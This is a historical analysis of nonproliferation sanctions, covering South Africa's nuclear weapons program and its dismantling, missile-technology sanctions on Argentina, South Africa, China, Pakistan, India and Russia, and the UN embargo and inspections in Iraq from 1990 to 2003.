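Alexander concludes that the cut-off spurred proliferation by giving South Africa a reason to master enrichment. The dates don't support this for the Y-plant, which was under construction four years before the first sanctions. The argument better fits a larger plant that South Africa began building in the late 1970s to make Koeberg's fuel. That plant reached full production in 1988 and closed in 1995 because its fuel cost too much in an oversupplied world market. The cut-off could well have kept such a plant going, although South Africa had hoped since the 1960s to profit from enriching its own uranium.

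The case is strongest for conventional arms. In November 1977 the UN Security Council made a voluntary arms embargo mandatory and told states not to help South Africa develop nuclear weapons. Armscor, the state arms company, expanded to make what the country could no longer import. With Israeli cooperation it became an exporter, and it later developed missiles. In 1979 the government put Armscor, which the embargo had strengthened, in charge of building the country's nuclear bombs.

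How much foreign help South Africa had with the bombs themselves remains uncertain. De Klerk, the president who gave them up, said that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country. The Mail & Guardian's *FW de Klerk's three lies* (1994) contradicted him with transcripts from the secret trial of a South African brigadier, which described nuclear collaboration with Israel. Liberman (2004), in *Israel and the South African Bomb*, found that a declassified South African military document from 1975 made earlier reports of an Israeli offer of nuclear warheads more credible. South Africa relied on foreign goods for the larger enrichment plant. In the 1980s officials stalled talks on safeguards there, partly because inspectors would have seen how much of the plant's technology came from abroad, and suppliers might then have tightened their controls.

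### Six bombs

Sources disagree about when South Africa decided to build a bomb. In 1971 a minister approved research on nuclear explosives for civilian uses such as mining, and in 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved their development and a test site. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), de Klerk dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974. Stumpf writes that the program's official aim was peaceful until about 1977. A US intelligence report quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* gives 1973. Stumpf argues that the fuel cut-off probably pushed South Africa toward the bomb, but if de Klerk's date is right, South Africa made the decision before the cut-off.

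In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had found a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The American ambassador warned of the most serious consequences for relations, and France threatened to withhold fuel from Koeberg. Vorster called off the test and promised that South Africa would not develop nuclear explosives. He gave up little, since the device did not yet contain enriched uranium and work on the weapons continued. In 1981 the foreign minister, Pik Botha, promised President Reagan that South Africa would not test without consulting Washington first, in return for help with Koeberg's fuel. South Africa made both promises when it still had fuel to lose or gain, which fits Stumpf's complaint that the United States threw away what little leverage it had by cutting off supplies.

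The Y-plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978, and by November 1979 it had made enough for one device. The device's uranium was only about 80 percent uranium-235, below the usual weapons grade. Armscor finished the first bomb that an aircraft could carry in December 1982. More followed at less than one a year, as fast as the plant could supply uranium. All were gun-type weapons, the simpler of the two basic designs. The government planned seven and completed six.

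Stumpf puts the total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The weapons budget was about 10 million rand a year in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million by the end of the decade. These budgets add up to far less than his total, presumably because most of the money went to enrichment. South Africa later declared a few hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

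An accident, not sanctions, caused the longest documented interruption. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the Y-plant. The plant was shut until the following April, and operators withdrew no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. Denial may have indirectly reduced the program's supply of bomb material, because the Y-plant had to serve the reactors too. For about seven months in 1986 it made low-enriched uranium for Koeberg test fuel instead. But since the government wanted only seven bombs, the loss may not have mattered much.

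Denying supplies did not stop South Africa from building the bomb, and there is little sign that it caused a long delay. South Africa already had the technology for enrichment, the hardest step, when the controls tightened, and its weapon design was simple. A country without its own uranium or years of American technical help would have been easier to stop. Supplier pressure generally had a poor record in these years. Paul lists eleven disputes over nuclear safeguards between 1974 and 1990 in which suppliers used sanctions, and finds that the sanctions had much success in only three, all against allies of the supplier.

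### When a concession buys nothing

In the mid-1980s South Africa came under much heavier economic pressure, mainly because of apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white minority rule. In 1985 foreign banks called in their loans, and that September President Reagan banned exports that would help the nuclear program. In 1986 Congress overrode his veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which imposed broad economic sanctions. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a history of the case based largely on South African and IAEA documents, cites an estimate that financial sanctions cost the country $15 billion to $27 billion. Between 1975 and 1991 the economy grew by about 1.6 percent a year while the population grew by 3 percent.

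On 3 September 1985 President P. W. Botha and senior ministers met to review the nuclear program. They kept the limit of seven bombs, dropped plans to make plutonium, and approved 36 million rand for new and improved facilities. Stumpf sees the limit as possibly the first sign of a retreat, while *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* treats the meeting as a decision to defy the sanctions. Both readings are plausible. A shortage of money may have kept the program small, but the ministers did not consider joining the NPT.

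This was partly because joining would have gained them little. In 1986 an American envoy told Pik Botha that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform at home. Under the decision rule, q was nearly as high as p, so keeping the bombs added little punishment. South African officials had reached this view years earlier. Andre Buys, who worked on the program, recalled their reasoning after the Kalahari crisis as "I at least want to be guilty" if he was going to be punished anyway.

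The threat of suspension from the IAEA was narrower but had more effect. In 1987 the agency's board voted 22 to 12 to suspend South Africa, and P. W. Botha announced that he was ready to negotiate on joining the NPT. He did this mostly to buy time, and it led the agency to put off the decision. His government built another warhead as late as 1989.

### Dismantling the arsenal

F. W. de Klerk became president on 20 September 1989 and approved a plan to dismantle the bombs in November. The Y-plant closed on 1 February 1990. Technicians began dismantling the bombs that July and had nearly finished by the end of June 1991. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July, the same day President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions in the Anti-Apartheid Act. An IAEA safeguards agreement followed in September.

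South Africa told the inspectors about its enriched uranium but not about the bombs. The treaty did not require it to disclose a past program, and officials feared that admitting to one would lead to a confrontation like the one then under way in Iraq. De Klerk revealed the arsenal on 24 March 1993. By then the United States had already lifted its nuclear sanctions, so part of the reward came before other governments knew for certain what South Africa had given up. The IAEA confirmed the dismantlement soon afterwards, but took until 2010 to conclude that no significant quantity of nuclear material was missing.

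### Why de Klerk gave up the bombs

Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews with South African nuclear policymakers to examine the roles of security, organizational politics and international pressure. In his 1993 speech, de Klerk put security first, citing the end of the Cold War and the December 1988 agreement under which Namibia would become independent and 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola. He said the bombs had become superfluous and an obstacle to better foreign relations. Möser's book also treats the end of the Cold War as the main cause of disarmament.

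The end of the threat was probably necessary for South Africa to disarm, but it does not fully explain the decision. South Africa had asked for talks on the NPT in July 1988, while the war in Angola was still going on. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (Van Wyk and Möser, 2019) attributes the request to fear that the fighting would escalate. After the December agreement, Botha's government kept the bombs and continued to invest in the program. Botha had only a few months left in office and Cuban troops were still leaving, so this is weak evidence that he would have kept the bombs indefinitely. But the change of president clearly mattered. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) recalls that de Klerk had always doubted the case for the weapons, which were useless in border wars.

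There is good evidence that isolation mattered too. In September 1988 the foreign ministry argued in a memorandum that the nuclear deterrent had brought more pressure on the country, and recommended joining the NPT. A year later, as Stumpf remembers it, de Klerk told a small group of ministers and officials that he would make South Africa a respected member of the world community again, and that this required becoming a full democracy and giving up its bombs. At a cabinet retreat that December he heard that oil was scarce and foreign debt was hurting the economy. He replied that the country could hold out another ten or fifteen years, but asked whether it wanted to. He had approved the dismantlement the month before, so this exchange is better evidence of why he gave up apartheid than of why he gave up the bombs.

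Bush's five conditions for lifting the broad American sanctions all concerned political reform, such as freeing political prisoners and repealing racial laws. Giving up the bombs could restore nuclear trade and improve South Africa's standing, but it could not end the most painful sanctions. When South African officials met the American, British and Soviet governments in December 1989, they learned that joining the NPT would bring them little while apartheid remained. Advocates of sanctions see a simpler lesson in the case. The National Interest (2019) stressed that disarmament followed a campaign of "biting international sanctions and isolation" and argued that North Korea may not yet be under enough pressure.

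Another explanation is that white leaders did not want a government led by Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) to inherit nuclear weapons. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* considers this one of the clearest motives, but Möser found no evidence for it in the archives or his interviews. The lack of evidence is hard to interpret, because the people he interviewed had good reason to deny a racist motive and, according to South African History Online, the government destroyed about 12,000 documents on the program. Some say it did so to keep a successor from rebuilding the bombs. But de Klerk's government left the enriched uranium in the country, and ANC governments have since resisted American efforts to get them to give it up. If fear of the ANC had been the main motive, one would expect de Klerk to have sent the uranium abroad.

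Cost and disorganization probably played smaller parts. In a 2018 VOA interview, *South Africa Leader Who Gave Up Nukes Says North Korea Is a Different Story*, de Klerk mentioned the expense, but the program was cheap. Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer who examined the program in person, thinks internal rivalry and missed deadlines also made the government more willing to give it up.

In the most convincing account, the end of the war removed South Africa's main reason for having the bombs, and the end of apartheid meant that giving them up could, for the first time, help end the country's isolation. Sanctions contributed by making that isolation more damaging, but most of the pressure came from measures against apartheid and little of it from the fuel cut-off.

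## Sanctions on missile buyers and sellers

South Africa was still developing a long-range missile while its technicians dismantled its nuclear bombs. In 1991 the United States penalized Armscor for the missile work under a new law that applies to both buyers and sellers of missile technology. Over the next decade American presidents used the law repeatedly against Chinese and Pakistani organizations, and in 1992 against India's space agency.

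### The export rules and the American law

Five Western governments began talks on missile exports in 1983. Canada and Japan joined them, and on 16 April 1987 the seven announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). They agreed to restrict exports of missiles and other unmanned systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers, which was their definition of a missile able to deliver a nuclear weapon. The MTCR, which now has 35 members, is an informal association, not a treaty, as NTI points out.

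Category I of the members' control list covers complete rockets above that threshold, including satellite launchers, along with their stages and large engines. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. Category II covers rockets that reach 300 kilometers with a lighter load, and a wide range of parts, materials and equipment, most of which have other uses. Members have more latitude over Category II exports, according to the MTCR (2017) handbook. Each government decides case by case under its own export laws.

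The MTCR has no penalties of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the US Congress first wrote explicit rules for trade sanctions over missile proliferation in 1990. The law, *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* in the U.S. Code, covers any foreign firm or agency that knowingly trades in listed equipment that helps a country outside the MTCR build missiles. It also covers anyone who attempts or facilitates such a trade. For Category II goods, the president must deny the offender missile-related government contracts and export licences for two years. Trading Category I goods brings a ban on all government contracts and all licensed American exports, and sometimes on imports. The president can waive the penalties, and governments that formally adopt the MTCR's rules gain some protection from them.

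These penalties work by cutting off business with the United States. They can hurt a company that launches American satellites, but a weapons laboratory that already buys nothing from the United States has little to lose.

### Argentina and South Africa

Argentina began its Condor II missile after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. Its air force wanted to carry a 500-kilogram warhead over 1,000 kilometers, far enough to hit the islands from the mainland. Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, more than $3 billion, and Egypt acted as go-between. According to NTI, about 20 West European firms and over 150 of their engineers took part in the project, supplying motors, guidance systems and launchers.

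The United States first targeted these suppliers. It pressed European firms to withdraw, and from 1987 the MTCR committed several of their governments to stricter export controls. In 1988 American prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born man, with conspiring to export missile materials. He later admitted illegally exporting 436 pounds of carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed his defense minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. Iraq, short of money after its war with Iran, stopped paying the same year.

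The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimated that continuing the missile program alone would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion, at a time when prices there were rising 40 percent a month. In September 1989 the new president, Carlos Menem, visited Washington and was told that Argentina could lose American credits and funding if it did not stop the program. A year later he told President Bush that the program was inactive. Argentina shipped the parts abroad, decided in 1993 to tear down the factory, and joined the MTCR that year. In return the United States agreed to sell it advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems. The last "missing" parts changed hands only in September 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993).

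Menem reportedly meant to cancel Condor II before he took office, and Argentina could hardly afford it without Iraqi money. The missile had never flown, and its guidance system still did not work properly. The government therefore already had good reasons to stop when its American credits came under threat. The threat probably affected how thoroughly Argentina stopped more than whether it stopped. The air force opposed giving in, and officials spent some time looking for peaceful uses for the factory before they agreed to destroy it.

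South Africa built its missile with Israeli help and test-fired a version in July 1989. The United States penalized Armscor in 1991, but Bush waived the penalties on the Israeli side after Israel promised to follow the MTCR's rules. South Africa tried to turn the missile into a satellite launcher, but gave up the project in 1993 and joined the MTCR in 1995.

South Africa's long-range missile had lost most of its military purpose before the penalties began, because such a costly missile is of little use without a nuclear warhead. But Bush had just lifted the broad sanctions over apartheid, so the missile was one of the remaining obstacles to normal trade with the United States. South Africa had more to gain from giving up the missile in 1993 than it would have had from giving up its bombs under P. W. Botha.

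### Chinese missiles for Pakistan

China revealed the M-11, a mobile solid-fuel missile, in 1988, and Pakistan reportedly signed a contract for it that year. Press reports put its range at about 290 kilometers, just under the MTCR's 300-kilometer threshold, but the United States judged that it could carry 500 kilograms the full 300 kilometers. In 1991 American intelligence spotted vehicles for launching the missile in Pakistan.

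That June the Bush administration penalized two Chinese companies and stopped licensing exports of missile technology, high-speed computers, and American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. It also penalized Pakistan's space agency, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*. The United States' leverage came from the satellites, because China earned money and prestige from commercial launches, and a 1989 agreement allowed it to launch nine American-built satellites by 1994.

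China soon offered to observe the MTCR's guidelines if the penalties ended, and the United States waived them in March 1992. By December there were reports of about two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed penalties again, this time on 11 Chinese entities and Pakistan's defense ministry. It found only that China had shipped missile parts, which fall under Category II. Within days the administration was offering to negotiate, and two American satellite makers, Hughes and Martin Marietta, lobbied hard to end the export ban. The penalties ended in November 1994, after China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers.

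That promise clearly covered the M-11, which the earlier one had not. But the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* points out that it left out missile technology, which the United States had twice penalized China for selling. By 1996 American intelligence agencies reportedly agreed that China was helping Pakistan build a missile factory, and most of them believed that more than 30 complete M-11s were stored in crates at a Pakistani air base. An official finding to that effect would have triggered the harsher Category I penalties, so the administration had a diplomatic and commercial reason to demand very strong proof.

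The official finding came in November 2000. China promised not to help other states develop nuclear-capable missiles and to publish a list of controlled exports (Scoblic, 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*), and Clinton waived the penalties for its past sales and resumed work on satellite licences. The State Department penalized the Pakistani recipients for acquiring complete missile systems, but conceded that the penalties would have very little economic effect because earlier sanctions already banned the same business (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*).

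Ten months later the United States penalized another Chinese company for selling missile parts to Pakistan (Wagner 2001, *Washington to Sanction China, Pakistan for Missile Cooperation*). China finally published its export rules in August 2002, with a list modeled on the MTCR's. Yet by the end of 2004 the George W. Bush administration had imposed sanctions on Chinese entities 13 times over missile or chemical transfers, by Kan's count (2004, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*).

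American pressure gradually led China to adopt new export controls. It did not keep the M-11 out of Pakistan, which was building its own missiles with Chinese help by the time the controls appeared. Syria is a better example of Chinese restraint. It reportedly paid a deposit in 1988 for the M-9, which has twice the M-11's range. China told American officials that it planned no such sale, and by 1996 there was no public evidence that any M-9s had arrived. Strategy may explain the difference better than sanctions do, since Pakistan was China's partner against India and Syria was mainly a customer.

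### Rocket engines for India

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, both kept extremely cold. It suits the upper stage of a rocket that lifts heavy satellites into high orbit. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) expected to need about 15 years to develop one on its own, or six if it imported the technology. Japan refused to sell, talks with the United States failed, and France's price was too high. In January 1991, ISRO signed a contract worth about $128 million with Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, for two complete engine stages and the technology to make more.

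According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), ISRO official S. Chandrashekhar warned that American law made sanctions inevitable and that the Soviet Union was too weak to withstand the pressure, but nobody at ISRO would listen. In May 1992 the United States barred Glavkosmos and ISRO for two years from receiving licensed American exports, selling to the United States or holding US government contracts. The State Department offered to consider a waiver if they ended the engine deal (*US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups*, 1992).

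India said it wanted the engines for communications satellites. The State Department's spokesman answered that such technology is "virtually identical, no matter what the purpose of it is" (Scherr 1992, *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*). This is true of much rocket technology but less so of cryogenic engines, whose fuel is hard to store in a missile that must be ready to launch. A group of 60 scientists, many of them American, argued that India could gain no military benefit from the engines (India Environment Portal, *Russia's selfish volte face*). The better argument for the penalties, set out in Frontline, was that learning to integrate the stages of a large rocket could help India build long-range missiles.

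Russia, which had inherited the contract, gave way only after the United States added incentives to the penalties. In 1993 the United States offered it $400 million over four years for work on the International Space Station, about three times the value of the Indian contract, and a share of the commercial launch market. Russia then agreed to follow the MTCR's guidelines and withhold the technology, but it still sold India seven finished stages. Some ISRO scientists said they had already received drawings of the engine, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*.

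The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability* reports that India set aside $108 million to develop its own engine and promised a test by the end of 1998. The engine did not fly successfully until 5 January 2014. Losing the Russian technology must have caused some of this delay, but ISRO had also neglected the field for years. In the 1970s it turned down a French offer of similar technology at a tiny fraction of the later price.

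The military effect is harder to find. In April 2012, almost two years before the cryogenic engine flew, India tested the Agni-V, a solid-fuel missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometers. The United States had delayed a satellite launcher, while India's missile program advanced using solid fuel. India joined the MTCR in 2016, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) expected Indian rockets to launch more foreign satellites as a result of looser American rules.

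### Paying sellers and pressing buyers

Russia was selling the engine technology for money, so it gave up that part of the deal when it was offered more. A seller can often make this choice without weakening its own defenses, so a sanctioning state with enough to offer can outbid the customer. China was a harder case because its missile sales also brought it political influence, and some of the profits went to arms dealers with family ties to its leaders. The people who would lose from a canceled missile sale would not necessarily gain from satellite launches.

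Rewarding a seller for restraint can also encourage it to withhold some concessions for the next negotiation. China obtained sanctions relief by promising restraint in 1992, 1994 and 2000, and the United States reported new missile transfers after each promise. The bargain with Russia was easier to enforce because the United States spread its payments over several years and the forbidden act was specific.

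Buyers have more at stake than sellers. Pakistan wanted missiles that could reach India, and it had already lost American aid in 1990 over its nuclear program, so further penalties for buying the M-11 added little. Einhorn and Van Diepen (2019) write in *Constraining Iran's Missile Capabilities* that Iran regards its missiles as indispensable because years of sanctions have weakened its air force. They add that it still imports key components and materials. Pressure on its suppliers may therefore slow the program even if no penalty would persuade Iran to end it. Argentina and South Africa did give up their missiles, but both had largely lost their reasons for wanting them.

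A success rate for missile sanctions would depend heavily on how one counted the M-11 dispute. The Chinese promises of 1992 and 1994 could count as successes under Bapat and colleagues' rules, but probably not under Pape's stricter ones. Pollack (2011) judges export-control diplomacy "partly effective" without counting successes. This diplomacy persuaded Russia and China to accept limits and kept Argentina out of the export market, but North Korea accepted no limits.

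### Why missiles are harder to contain

No general treaty forbids states from owning or selling ballistic missiles. The limits that the UN Security Council placed on Iraq's missiles after the 1991 war were an exception. China broke its promises and American law by making its sales to Pakistan, but it did not violate a treaty. No inspectorate like the IAEA existed to check what Pakistan had received.

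Many governments also see missiles as ordinary weapons. Chinese officials disputed that missiles are more destabilizing than aircraft, and some buyers treat the two as substitutes. After Congress refused to let Saudi Arabia have more than 60 F-15 fighters, the Saudis secretly bought an estimated 36 intermediate-range missiles from China in 1987 for $3 billion to $3.5 billion.

Missiles don't depend on a single material that suppliers can guard, as nuclear weapons do on highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A state can start by buying short-range missiles, learn to copy them, and then extend their range, and it can do part of this work in a civilian space program. Controls have more effect on the later steps. A State Department official told CBS News in 2000 that the shorter a missile's range, the less Iran depended on foreign technology.

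North Korea began exporting ballistic missiles in 1987, the year the MTCR was founded. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* argues that stricter enforcement among MTCR members does nothing to reduce demand, so it mostly raises the profits of sellers outside the regime. Syria apparently never received its M-9 missiles from China, but in August 1996 it test-fired a Scud-C that was probably North Korean.

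## Sanctions tied to inspections: Iraq, 1990 to 2003

Unlike Syria and Pakistan, Iraq came under a binding UN limit on its missiles after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council also ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and kept it under a near-total trade embargo while inspectors checked that it complied with both demands. Iraq got rid of nearly all the banned weapons within a few years, but the embargo lasted almost thirteen years. The Council lifted it only after the United States had invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

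### The bargain in Resolution 687

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council passed Resolution 661, which banned almost all trade and financial dealings with Iraq except for medicine and, in humanitarian cases, food. The purpose was to get Iraqi troops out of Kuwait. An American-led coalition drove them out by force and stopped fighting on 28 February 1991, but the Council kept the embargo and gave it a new purpose.

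*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* set out the terms on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to let international inspectors destroy or remove its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometers, half the range at which the MTCR's limits begin. It also had to surrender any material usable in a nuclear weapon, and to declare its holdings of all these items within fifteen days. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would handle the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the IAEA would handle the nuclear one. Both would then monitor Iraq to make sure it did not restart the programs.

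In return, the ban on Iraqi exports, which mostly meant oil, would end once the Council had approved a fund to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", a much vaguer test that could cover almost anything. The arms embargo had no end date. Iraq could now import food freely, but without oil exports it had little money to buy any.

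The promise had another weakness. The oil embargo would end only when the Council agreed that the inspectors had finished their work, and any permanent member could veto that decision.

### Hidden weapons and secret destruction

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group questioned captured officials and read captured files to find out what Iraq had done with its weapons. Its *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) reports that Saddam Hussein at first expected sanctions to last no more than three years and thought he could outlast them. Iraq declared part of its chemical and missile arsenals and tried to hide its nuclear and biological programs entirely. Inspectors often announced a visit a day ahead, so Iraqi officials could remove material overnight and bring it back after the inspectors left.

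Iraq's nuclear program employed several thousand people and was trying to enrich uranium with both centrifuges and giant electromagnets. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, Iraq began a crash effort after the invasion of Kuwait to make a single bomb by diverting research reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The war stopped this effort, and by then Iraq had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium and was running one centrifuge on a test stand.

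Coalition air forces wrecked most of Iraq's nuclear facilities but never found the main centrifuge laboratory. Inspectors then uncovered much of what the bombing had missed. In June and July 1991 they seized parts of the electromagnetic equipment, and Iraq admitted to the program and dug up large quantities of buried machinery for the inspectors to destroy.

The inspections were much more thorough than Saddam had expected. In July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons industries, to secretly destroy large numbers of weapons that Iraq had not declared. The Iraqis did not document the destruction properly, so they could never prove it afterwards and got no credit for giving up the weapons. Amir al-Saadi, one of Saddam's advisers, later compared the damage this decision did to Iraq with that done by the invasion of Kuwait.

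Iraq also refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it believed sanctions would last as long as the inspectors stayed. Meanwhile, its economic output per person fell from $2,304 in 1989 to an estimated $495 in 1995, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Finance and Procurement*.

### From Hussein Kamel's defection to the end of inspections

By the summer of 1995, Iraqi leaders were demanding an end to the oil embargo and threatening to stop cooperating if they did not get it. On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. On 9 August, Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan.

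Saddam's government did not know what Kamel would tell the UN, so it hurried to confess before he could speak. It withdrew its threat and its latest biological declaration, and admitted to a larger program. It sent UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, to a chicken farm that belonged to Kamel, where Ekeus found boxes of weapons documents. Security officers had just moved the boxes there to make Kamel look responsible for hiding them. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the lids, as if someone had thrown dirt over them. Kamel himself told UN officials in Jordan that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, and relatives killed him within days.

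Iraq regarded the documents as a gesture of goodwill, but UNSCOM saw them as proof that the country's most senior officials had been deceiving it for four years. In 1996 the inspectors had Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, destroyed and began searching the security services and presidential sites for more papers. Around the same time, Iraq ordered its weapons scientists, on pain of death, to hand over any documents they had at home. Iraq was probably complying more fully than before, but UNSCOM had less reason than ever to believe it.

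Two discoveries in 1998 ended the relationship between Iraq and the inspectors. In June, news leaked that laboratory tests had found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi warheads, although later tests in France and Switzerland were inconclusive. In July, an inspector at air force headquarters found a record of the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials took it from the inspector. The Iraq Survey Group later learned that the officials were worried Iran would use such evidence to sue for damages, but to the inspectors it looked like more concealment.

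Saddam suspended cooperation on 5 August and stopped all of UNSCOM's work on 31 October. He gave way two weeks later under the threat of an air strike, but UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, soon reported that Iraq was still obstructing its work. The inspectors left on 15 December, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing the next morning. No UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq under the Council's disarmament mandate for almost four years.

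### Why compliance went unrewarded

In May 1991, weeks after Resolution 687, President George H. W. Bush said that he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam was in power. His deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, said the same. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. That November President Clinton said sanctions would last as long as Saddam did, and in October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. The resolution did not make his removal a condition for lifting sanctions, but the United States could veto lifting them, so its intentions mattered more than the text.

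Like South Africa in the mid-1980s, Iraq could expect sanctions whether or not it kept a weapons program, so q was again nearly as high as p. Iraqi leaders understood this, and Saddam liked to ask his ministers whether they preferred sanctions with inspectors or without them. Between 1994 and 1998 senior Iraqis repeatedly told Ekeus and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, that Iraq wanted a dialogue with the United States and could become its best friend in the region. Alexander, whose study covers Iraq as well as South Africa, concludes that threats to overthrow a government discourage it from changing its weapons policy, especially when Congress attaches further conditions.

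This explains the breakdown in 1998 better than it explains the early concealment, because Iraq filed its first false declaration in April 1991, before Bush and Gates spoke. Iraq's lies up to 1995 also made it easy for American officials to argue that no Iraqi declaration could be trusted. And Saddam had a reason to leave some doubt about his weapons. He feared Iran more than he feared the United States, and thought a clean report from the inspectors would show Iran how weak he was. An honest American offer to lift the embargo would have removed one obstacle to full disclosure, but it would not have removed his fear of Iran.

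Even so, Iraq gave up a great deal after the American statements, including the secret stocks it destroyed in July 1991. It presumably hoped that France, Russia and China would get the embargo lifted or stop observing it.

### Oil for food

In August 1991, the Council first offered to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine. Saddam refused. He was telling the world that sanctions were starving Iraqis, and he expected relief to reduce the pressure on the Council to lift the sanctions. Resolution 986 renewed the offer in April 1995, with a limit of $1 billion in oil every ninety days. Iraq accepted in May 1996, when its economy was close to ruin, and exports began that December.

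Buyers paid for the oil into an account the UN controlled. The UN spent the money on humanitarian goods, compensation for victims of the invasion (at first 30 percent), and its own costs, including the inspections. Iraq received supplies but no cash. The Council later raised the limit on exports, then removed it in 1999. Revenue grew from $4.2 billion in 1997 to almost $18 billion in 2000. Over the whole program, the GAO's *Lessons Learned from Oil for Food Program* (2006) counted more than $67 billion in oil revenue and $31 billion in aid delivered.

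But the Council let Iraq choose its own buyers and suppliers, and Saddam demanded kickbacks from them. A company selling $1 million worth of trucks, for example, might bill the UN account for $1.1 million and pay the extra $100,000 to the Iraqi government as a supposed service fee. Oil buyers paid a secret surcharge on each barrel. Iraq first asked for 50 cents, but so many customers stopped buying that it had cut the surcharge to 10 cents by late 2002.

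Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led an independent inquiry into the program. It found that about half of the 4,500 companies involved had made illegal payments totaling $1.8 billion, according to VOA's *Volcker Report Says 2,000 Firms Made Illegal Oil-For-Food Payments*. The inquiry linked kickbacks on humanitarian goods to the contracts of 2,253 companies and oil surcharges to those of 139, according to figures quoted by the Heritage Foundation. The kickbacks made up more than $1.5 billion of the total, the newspaper Dawn reported.

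Iraq made far more from smuggling oil, almost $11 billion according to Volcker's inquiry (Democracy Now!, 2005). The Iraq Survey Group also arrived at nearly $11 billion, but its total covers all illicit income from 1991 to 2003, including the kickbacks. More than $7.5 billion of that total came from trade agreements with neighboring governments. Jordan alone accounted for over $4.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hussein Made $11 Billion Off Illicit Oil Sales, CIA Reports*.

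The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2005) heard evidence that the United States and other UN members had acquiesced in Iraq's open sale of oil to Jordan, Turkey, Egypt and Syria. Jordan and Turkey were American allies that the embargo had hurt, and the United States chose not to hurt them further. The embargo's main supporter had therefore agreed to tolerate the largest breach of it. Even so, the UN account took in about six times as much money as Saddam collected illegally.

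Saddam also used the program to win support on the Council. Iraq gave 32 percent of its contracts to Russia and favored French and Chinese companies, while it refused to sell oil to American, British and Japanese companies. The Iraq Survey Group judged the results mixed at best. Russia's commercial interests gave it a reason to support Iraq, but its wider interests limited that support.

### What the embargo did to Iraqis

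In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published a survey of child deaths in Iraq. In the center and south, which Saddam's government controlled, the death rate for children under five had apparently risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. In the self-governing Kurdish north it had fallen slightly. UNICEF calculated that if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s, half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998.

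The figure of half a million child deaths was already famous before UNICEF's survey. A 1995 letter in the medical journal *The Lancet* had estimated 567,000 child deaths based on a small survey in Baghdad, but follow-up interviews later failed to confirm many of the recorded deaths. When a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright in 1996 about half a million dead children, she answered that the price was worth it, which she later regretted saying. UNICEF's much larger survey seemed to confirm the figure. It compared actual deaths with the number expected if child mortality had kept falling, without the 1991 war or the uprisings that followed, but many people took the result as a count of children killed by sanctions.

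The 1999 survey was wrong. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli, demographers at the London School of Economics, compared it in 2017 with three large surveys from the years after Saddam's fall, none of which found a big rise in child deaths after 1990. They concluded that his government had manipulated the 1999 data. It was well placed to do so because its own employees had carried out the interviews in the center and south. The later surveys asked mothers about births and deaths many years earlier, and surely missed some because mothers had forgotten them or left the country. But it is unlikely that three separate surveys all missed an increase that large.

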